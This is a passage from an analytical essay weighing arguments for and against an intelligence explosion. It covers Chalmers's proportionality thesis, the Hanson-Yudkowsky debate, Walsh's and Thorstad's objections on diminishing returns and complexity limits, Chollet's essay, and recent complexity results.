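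The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements will approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this, because each improvement must be at least δ. He is right, but the definitions don't guarantee that each machine can produce a successor that meets them. In the series that never reaches 122, the machine that scores 110 can produce only a 5 per cent improvement, so by Chalmers's definition it has no successor. McDermott's objection therefore applies to the proportionality thesis rather than the induction.

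Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. His main example is Alan Turing, who was a somewhat better designer than the average person and produced a computer where the average person would have produced nothing important. In the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a reader using the name antigonus pointed out that a basic computer is less intelligent than an average human, let alone Turing. The example is therefore no evidence of how hard it is to design something more intelligent than oneself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues more generally that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the reasons to expect slower growth.

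A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that shows how much the thesis matters. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that human brains limit how far the process could go. A defender of Good can say that machines have no such fixed brain, which is a relevant difference, but that claim needs its own evidence.

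Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his whole case might depend on it. Several commentators argued instead that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He answered that engineers could supply those too, and that the argument would still work.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume a single thing called intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and others that people care about, such as curing diseases. If the connection is weak, machines could become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at medicine. Chalmers expects the connection to be strong enough to make the explosion interesting, partly because a good designer of machines could design one for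 medicine.

### Better is not the same as sooner

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it sets no limit on how long each generation takes. If each of the 49 generations took ten years, superintelligence would take 490 years. Chalmers acknowledges that the conclusion of his induction leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

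This gap is easy to overlook because "a better designer" sounds as though it already means "a faster one". *Humanity in the Age of AI* restates Good's argument with a machine that redesigns itself "faster and more effectively" than human engineers could, but Good wrote only of "better machines" in his famous passage. Even a machine that works faster than people on the same task may need longer for the next one, because it is harder.

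Suppose people take 10 years to build a level-1 machine and would need 40 years to build level 2 by themselves. The level-1 machine builds level 2 in 12 years. It is more than three times as good a designer as its creators, but the second step still takes longer than the first. The table continues the pattern for one more level.

| Designer | Years to build level 1 | Years to build level 2 | Years to build level 3 |
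|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Level-1 machine | – | 12 | 48 |
| Level-2 machine | – | – | 14.4 |

In each column, better designers finish the same job sooner. But the waits along the diagonal, where each machine builds its own successor, grow from 10 years to 12 and then 14.4. An intelligence explosion requires these waits to shrink. Whether they do also depends on what counts as one level, so anyone who claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down has to say what the levels measure.

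Antigonus made the same point in terms of IQ. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be much better than people at building an AI with an IQ of 190, but that doesn't mean it can do so in less time than people took to build the first AI. He said the two claims are "conflated shockingly often" and gave Bostrom's early article as an example.

Bostrom's book separates them. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion, gives his formula:

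rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the table, level 2 is four times as hard for people to build as level 1, but the level-1 machine applies only three and a third times as much power as they did. Four divided by three and a third is 1.2, so the step takes 1.2 times as long as the previous one. If the machine had been five times as good as people, it would have finished in 8 years and progress would have sped up. Both sides have to estimate optimization power and recalcitrance, because the formula alone doesn't show whether progress will slow down or speed up.

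Bostrom argues that the difficulty could be low, partly because of "overhangs", stocks of computing power or written knowledge that a new system could exploit as soon as it appeared. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers had probably used up these stocks already, and that each stock can give only one boost. If so, the argument for fast growth has to rest on a large increase in effort. Bostrom expects more people to join a promising project, and the system itself to eventually do most of the work. That is plausible, but effort still has to increase more than difficulty does.

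Copying and speed can also be one-off boosts. If the machines in the table ran ten times as fast, level 2 would take 1.2 years and level 3 would take 1.44, so the waits would still be getting longer. But people who had waited 10 years for level 1 might reasonably call two more levels in under three years an explosion. A defender who cares about how much time society has to react could accept the whole objection and still be worried.

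For the waits between generations to keep shrinking, AI researchers have to keep getting faster, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, where they double the speed of the computers they run on. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity. Chalmers notes that it is logically independent of Good's, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports the sceptics' answer that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing. If a generation takes three months of thinking and nine months of experiments, even infinitely fast thinking shortens it only from twelve months to nine.

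Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time" and treats it separately from the size of the improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction, warning that machines can get better at improving machines for a few generations without sustained acceleration.

### Could one project race ahead?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how suddenly an AI could become powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is the sound of something taking off.) They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented, but disagreed about whether a single AI might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought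 Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. He saw jumps in the growth rate at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and from their pattern he expected another that would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. He doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself, but anyone who cites him as a sceptic of explosive growth in general has misunderstood him.

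Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better tools still. Engelbart led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson argued that this was an ideal opportunity for runaway improvement, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, so a few brilliant ideas don't put one team far ahead.

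Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools improved, but the brains that used them stayed the same. In his account, this has been the pattern throughout history, since natural selection produced cats and people who never redesigned natural selection, and scientists improved science without redesigning the brain. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would remove this barrier, because the improver would itself improve. He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance it travels grows steadily, but if its speed depends on how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially.

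The comparison shows why feedback matters, but exponential growth can be slow, and Yudkowsky knew that some loops die out. For example, an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but repeating this doesn't keep producing faster compilers. He thought a self-improving AI would improve little below some threshold and rapidly above it, but he didn't say where the threshold was. He answered the objection that each improvement might need exponentially more effort by arguing that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure and had not needed exponentially longer for each step towards human intelligence. This is real evidence, but only about the steps up to human intelligence, and the dispute is about what happens after that.

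Much of the debate was about method. Hanson used concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on many cases, and complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own. Hanson checked Yudkowsky's concepts against history and found that they fitted badly. For example, Yudkowsky had treated writing as one of the main inventions that start a new epoch, but few early farmers could write, and writing did little for farming.

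Yudkowsky accused Hanson of extending a pattern past the point where its causes change. He had already made the same complaint about forecasters who extend the trend in computing past the arrival of superhuman AI. He also objected that to put farming and self-improving AI in the same series was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that all reasoning about new things borrows concepts from old ones, and that those concepts should be judged by whether they suit the purpose.

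Both complaints are fair. Hanson's series has only four members, and he estimated a 25–50% chance that it would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky said that his method could support a claim like "Things should speed up here", but not a claim about how much a doubling time would shrink. Whether one project can take over depends on the size of that change.

If rivals can copy any improvement after three months, a leading project that doubles its abilities every month is never more than eight times as capable as they are. If it doubles them every hour, it pulls ahead by a factor of more than 16 million on the first day, and copying hardly matters. Hanson found such rapid growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's position to believe, because it would leave other teams no time to react, and he asked for a more detailed argument on this point.

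## The case that improvement will slow down or hit limits

Many critics of the intelligence explosion accept that machines may surpass people, but doubt that runaway growth would follow. Walsh expects superhuman AI and argues only against runaway growth. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. If they are right, somebody could build a machine better than any human researcher without setting off an intelligence explosion.

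In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to each of Walsh's six arguments. He is partly answering himself, because he had published nearly the same objections a year before Walsh. He calls the overlap a "successful replication" that gives the shared conclusions extra weight. But two people thinking of the same objection shows only that it is easy to think of, whereas two chemists who get the same result from separate experiments have each checked something about the world.

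### Speed and the human level

Walsh first argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog might learn to play a decent game after thousands of years of training. He also points to Intel's 286 processor, which was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. This comparison supports Walsh at least as much, because a faster 286 would still need somebody to write the speech recognition software, and the dog has no equivalent software for chess.

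Walsh is right that speed can't replace a missing ability. But a machine that can already do AI research would do more of it if it ran faster, and Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog isn't evidence about such a machine.

Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and other futures that never arrived. Pinker is right that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it will happen. But Good and Chalmers gave arguments for the singularity, and Pinker's list doesn't show what is wrong with those arguments.

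The second argument is that human intelligence is nothing special. Copernicus and Darwin taught us to distrust claims that humans are special, so Walsh asks why runaway growth should start at our level rather than anywhere else on the scale from cockroach to human. Some of his opponents say the human level is special because only people can design new intelligence. Walsh considers this circular because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to start a singularity, which is part of what his opponents have to prove.

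Yampolskiy answers with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds roughly that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. Human beings are universal computers in that sense, but so is a 286 with enough memory, so being universal is not enough to make an intelligence explosion likely. A more modest answer is that people currently do the research that improves AI, and machines could take over that work once they reach the level of a good human researcher. That level therefore matters in practice, even if it is nothing special in nature.

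### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh's third argument is that believers in the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. He considers this one of the strongest arguments, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest of the six. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but deep learning itself had improved slowly, through the work of human researchers rather than speech recognisers. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

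Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. This repeats the first step of Good's argument and leaves open how much improvement remains to be found.

Walsh's examples are also weak. A speech recogniser can't do research of any kind, so its failure to improve deep learning is weak evidence about a machine that can. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a new algorithm, discovered by an internal version of the company's Claude model, for one of the central problems of computer science. This shows that an AI system can invent better methods as well as apply existing ones, although it doesn't show that Claude can improve itself, because the algorithm has nothing to do with machine learning.

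The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can copy and edit software far more easily than brains. Walsh's distinction is still useful, because a high score on a medical exam is poor evidence that a machine can improve AI. Anyone who predicts an explosion needs evidence specifically about AI research.

### Diminishing returns

In his fourth argument, Walsh imagines a system that improves itself forever, each time by half as much as the time before. He says it would never more than double its intelligence. That figure assumes that the first improvement adds half of the starting level. If the first improvement tripled the system's intelligence, the same rule would bring it close to five times its starting level, so a limit on improvement isn't necessarily a low one.

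Yampolskiy points out that the total can also grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … He then says it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish at all. But not knowing which of two things will happen doesn't make them equally likely, and the record of other research supports Walsh.

Thorstad cites evidence that research in several fields has become less productive. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy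 fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, so machines would face the same problem as human researchers.

Thorstad is probably right that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. But regulation also made drug research more expensive, and his figures measure progress per unit of effort, while an intelligence explosion would greatly increase the effort. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, argued that AI systems' research output could grow faster than the difficulty, so progress would speed up even as each doubling became harder. Chips kept improving exponentially while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, because companies hired more people and spent more money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, which is reasonable for human researchers. To conclude that a past slowdown must continue after machines join the work, he would also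 have to show that their effort could not keep up with the difficulty.

### The complexity brake

Returns may also diminish because the subject gets harder. Walsh takes this idea from Paul Allen, who argued in a 2011 article with Mark Greaves that the singularity was not near. Allen held that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need ever more specialised knowledge and complicated theories. He called this the "complexity brake". He argued that smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human thought, which scientists had only begun to develop.

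*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) excerpts the article and Kurzweil's reply. Allen had said that Kurzweil's laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that unpredictable projects add up to a predictable trend, just as a gas follows the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict where one of its molecules will go. The analogy shows that a trend can be regular when its parts are not. But it gives no reason to think this trend will last, because physicists can explain how a gas behaves from the way its molecules move, and Kurzweil had no comparable theory of how the work of engineers produces the trend.

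Kurzweil's reply about the brain is better. Allen had described every neural circuit as unique. Kurzweil answered that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, far too little to specify 100 trillion connections separately, so the brain must repeat a much smaller set of patterns. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. Biologists published the human genome more than twenty years ago and still can't work out from it how people think.

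AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides Allen's argument into three routes to human-level AI: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen said little about the third except that AI research seemed far from success and was not speeding up. AI Impacts objects that without measurements, nobody can tell whether slow progress will reach a particular goal by 2045. Developers have since made much progress by the third route. The complexity brake may well hold back brain science, but neural networks became useful before anyone understood human thought. Kurzweil's best answer to Allen was a passing remark in his reply that much of AI had progressed without insight into the brain.

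### Limits and bottlenecks

Walsh's fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, like Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter. He adds that the constants of physics might be changing, perhaps faster than machines improve, but this is speculation, and his first point doesn't depend on it.

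A common mistake is to infer that a limit is near because it exists. Walsh avoids this, saying there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, and equally little reason to suppose that the limit is far above us. But then his argument hardly counts against an intelligence explosion, since a limit of unknown height could stop progress next year or after a millionfold improvement. Dunbar's number is also an odd example, because it comes from a correlation among primates between larger brains and larger groups. The limit therefore rises with brain size, and engineers can build bigger computers.

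Thorstad gives more specific evidence. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. This is good evidence that engineers can't go on shrinking transistors for much longer, but weaker evidence that AI progress will slow, because AI can also improve through better software, different kinds of chip or more chips.

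Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who expects AI to make research a thousand times faster has to explain how it would speed up every step. But a tenfold increase would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Thorstad first writes that a single bottleneck can slow growth, and later that one is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". His example supports only the first claim, because the second requires that nobody can widen the bottleneck or find a way around it.

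### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Thorstad's fifth reason for doubt is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling rose roughly linearly. If intelligence had kept pace with transistors, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad thinks many readers will find implausible. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

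For chess and Go, this conclusion depends on the choice of scale. The usual measure is the Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. How fast those odds rise with computing power depends on how many points each doubling adds.

| Points per doubling of computing power | Each doubling multiplies the odds by | Ten doublings multiply the odds by |
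|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 80 | 1.58 | 100 |
| 120 | 2.00 | 1,000 |

In every row, exponential growth in computing power is enough to produce exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad is still right that performance can grow more slowly than computing power. Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, but at 80 points per doubling they multiply the odds by only 100.

Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential increases. Winning odds are one such measure, at least for games. Neither winning odds nor ratings is obviously the better measure of intelligence, but Thorstad's argument depends on having a reason to prefer ratings.

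The Elo point doesn't help singularity proponents with weather or oil, where performance measures don't convert into odds so neatly. But some measures could never show explosive growth. Protein-folding contests commonly score predictions out of 100. A program that goes from 60 to 90 has raised its score by only half, but it may have gone from useless to indispensable. Thorstad also cites scaling laws, which relate a model's computing power and data to its prediction error, and an error can't fall below zero.

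The choice of scale also matters to his dispute with Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine takes seven and a half months to double its intelligence, but the formula reaches infinity after a year and a half. Bostrom assumes that AI systems had been doubling in ability every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant. The same effort would then have been producing larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, must have been falling. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, effort rises while recalcitrance falls, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

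Thorstad correctly objects that human effort was not constant, since the effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He infers that recalcitrance was rising, but for chips his figure implies that it fell. A doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 50,000-fold. With that correction, intelligence in Bostrom's model grows a little more slowly but still reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence does not rise in step with transistors, does threaten the model, but he and Bostrom would both need a scale for intelligence to settle it.

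### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. No program can solve an undecidable problem in every case, however fast it runs. Other problems are solvable in principle, but the work grows exponentially. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Walsh adds that shortcuts have limits too, so a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some problems well, "even approximately".

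Yampolskiy correctly replies that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. He also suggests that quantum computers or other new machines might escape the limits. But a quantum computer can't solve undecidable problems either, and most experts doubt that it could quickly solve all the hard problems that matter here.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that the theorems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the work grows exponentially for the known exact methods. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

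Finding the best settings for a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, but developers train useful networks every day. The essay also criticizes an example from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. He argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people, and mentioned chess and Go as games that machines had already mastered. Both games are hard in the sense he meant. These examples show why it is a mistake to conclude that useful problems are out of reach because some problems are intractable in the worst case.

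The limits of computation presumably apply to brains too. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't need perfect methods to defeat humanity, only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. Walsh's argument therefore supports an absolute limit on what machines can do, but not a limit close to what people can do.

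The writer Ramez Naam, whom the essay also quotes, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He says that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because √2 is about 70 per cent of 2. But by the same rule, a team with intelligence at level 1 could have built only a level-1 machine, and Naam assumes that it built a level-2 one. If the team could do that, the AI could build a level-2.83 machine in the same time, which is 41 per cent more intelligent than itself.

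Later machines in this corrected series reach 3.36 and 3.67 but never pass 4, so Naam's claim that there would be no runaway still holds despite his error. However, the calculation assumes that each machine starts from scratch. If each one builds on its predecessor's work, the levels run 2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.80 and so on without a ceiling, but each step is less than 2, so there is still no explosion. The essay objects that Naam also keeps resources fixed, when a capable machine might obtain thousands of times more computing power. Nobody has shown that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence.

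### What AI proved about hard problems

In October 2026 AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions in complexity theory, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero.

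Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains how OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In the new algorithm, *c* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to (log log *n*)/√(log *n*). Anthropic independently reached the same conclusion in its paper on 3-SAT. A simpler refutation followed within a month, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

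Fortnow is careful about what the result covers. The table applies his account to the kinds of problem that matter for Walsh's argument.

| Problem | What the refutation changed |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT | The worst-case time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c* |
| Travelling salesman | Nothing: the best exact method still takes about 2^*n* steps |
| Subset Sum (do some of these numbers add up to a given total?) | Nothing: about 2^(*n*/2) steps |
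| P versus NP | Still open |
| Undecidable problems | Nothing: no program can solve them in every case |

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is far slower than that. It also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

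Walsh did not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect his argument. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to support him would need another reason. But it would be another argument from fallacy to conclude that everything researchers derived from the hypothesis is now false, and Fortnow explicitly warns against that conclusion.

Another October result even supports Walsh's argument. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. One consequence concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An efficient standard method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more. This is the sort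 of limit on approximation that Walsh described, though it applies to the worst possible network, and computers often do much better on ordinary ones.

The refutation does more to weaken a common reason for believing that problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, includes his list from two years earlier of reasons to think that various problems have no fast solution. For each problem, the first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find one, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". The same reason supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, until AI systems found a method that people had missed. A limit inferred from human failure may therefore apply only to humans, whereas a proved limit, such as undecidability, also applies to machines.

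AI is not close to solving everything. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, and he believes that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. If he struggles to think of examples, Walsh's limits may be real and still make little difference to what machines can achieve.

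### How strong the evidence has to be

Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. He thinks sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence qualifies, since rapid growth usually levels off, as it did with world population. One reader of the forum post objected that economic growth has sped up over most of human history, so someone who expects that pattern to continue would find a very large increase in machine intelligence less surprising. The principle is sound, but people who reason from different historical trends will disagree about which claims are extraordinary.

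Thorstad applies the standard well to the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, while the proportionality thesis has to hold through many later generations of machines. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

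Bostrom suggested that a new AI might improve quickly by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library, and it has improved our abilities only to a limited degree. A machine that had read it all might do better than we have, since no single person has, but Thorstad is right that a single boost would not amount to sustained, explosive growth. He also points out that Bostrom says one software insight might produce superintelligence but gives no evidence that this is likely.

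These objections remove reasons to believe in an explosion, so Thorstad is right to conclude that "substantial confidence" in one would be inappropriate. Earlier in the same paper he makes a much stronger claim, that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". His evidence on diminishing returns and bottlenecks makes an explosion less likely, but it is far from enough to make the hypothesis uncontroversially false.

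Another reader of the post asked why the growth has to be "sustained" when a few days of explosive improvement might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, whatever the growth rate is afterwards. Thorstad's arguments work best against the prediction that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people. The reader was worried about machines that are merely more intelligent than people, which Walsh also expects.

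## The case that superhuman machines are impossible or meaningless

Walsh and Thorstad argue mainly about what would happen after machines reached the human level. Other critics say that a machine could not take over its own improvement, that there is no reason to expect machines to surpass people, or that phrases like "smarter than humans" and "technological singularity" have no clear meaning. If any of them is right, it is pointless to ask how fast machines would improve beyond the human level.

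### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, wrote the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argues that there is no general intelligence, only minds specialised for particular problems, such as being an octopus or being human. In support, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

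The theorem is true, but most possible problems have no pattern. Suppose that every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads, and no method can beat guessing. But the real world is full of patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives tails one chance in six.

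| Source of the flips | Always predict 73% heads | Laplace's rule | A person keeping count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Right from the start | Close after a few hundred flips | Close after a few hundred flips |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Badly wrong forever | Close after a few hundred flips | Close after a few hundred flips |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Badly wrong forever | Settles on one-third heads | Predicts every flip |
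| All sequences equally likely | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

The person handles more kinds of world than Laplace's rule, which handles more than the fixed prediction, so the person can reasonably be called the most general of the three, even though nobody can predict the last source. The theorem rules out a machine that is good at every conceivable problem, but a superintelligence would only have to beat people at the problems this world contains.

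Chollet also argues that a brain is useless without the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but replies that "some" could mean three days instead of thirty years. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself, and ended up far better than any human player. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't need a human upbringing. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could produce all its experience inside a computer, while a machine that designs drugs has to wait for cells to grow.

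Chollet says that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that nobody else can and take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that human brains all have nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a different design could do. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. However, people had much the same brains 10,000 years ago and didn't build rockets either, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture, as Chollet says. Brains must matter too, because chimpanzees raised in human homes still don't learn engineering.

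Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over centuries, but he thinks such a machine could no more build its own superior than a single human could. The comparison would be fair if the machine had to work alone, but it would have the same libraries, computers and colleagues as a human researcher, and Chollet gives no separate reason why it couldn't do more with them. Yudkowsky adds that groups of people waste much of their combined brainpower. For example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters.

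Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Robots make better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more territory, and investors use their profits to make more profits. He says that bottlenecks always appear and that progress ends up linear or S-shaped. He also claims that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which has grown roughly that way for a long time. Chollet's own example of reinvested profits also counts against him, since it is a standard example of exponential growth.

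However, neither example gives any reason to expect an explosion. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. It grows exponentially, but its owner will never experience a "wealth explosion".

Chollet's strongest example is science, the system he considers most like a self-improving AI. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history and blames human bureaucracy, but offers little evidence that machines would avoid the problem. Chollet calls the progress "measurably linear" without naming a unit of measurement. If he is right, a growing number of physicists produced a steady amount of progress, which supports Thorstad's argument about diminishing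 returns but doesn't make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress in AI might speed up only fiftyfold. His estimate implies that bottlenecks would remove most of the gain, but most people would still call fifty years of progress in one year an explosion.

### An argument that proves too much

In a 2026 video for a Stockholm research institute, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues against the prediction that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She says the prediction depends on machines that can build machines smarter than themselves, but nobody can state "exactly what operations" such a machine would have to carry out, and anyone who could would have built it already. She concludes that the prediction is "purely speculative" and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

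The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) makes a similar point in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*: "We have no idea how to create such machines." He adds that if they are possible at all, they are still "many, many key technical innovations away". These two claims are in tension, because someone who has no idea how to create such machines can't know how many innovations they require.

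In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) replies to Hattiangadi that her argument proves too much. One can test an argument for this fault by keeping its form and changing its subject to one where the answer is already known. If the new conclusion is plainly false, the original argument is flawed too, unless its defender can point to a relevant difference between the two subjects.

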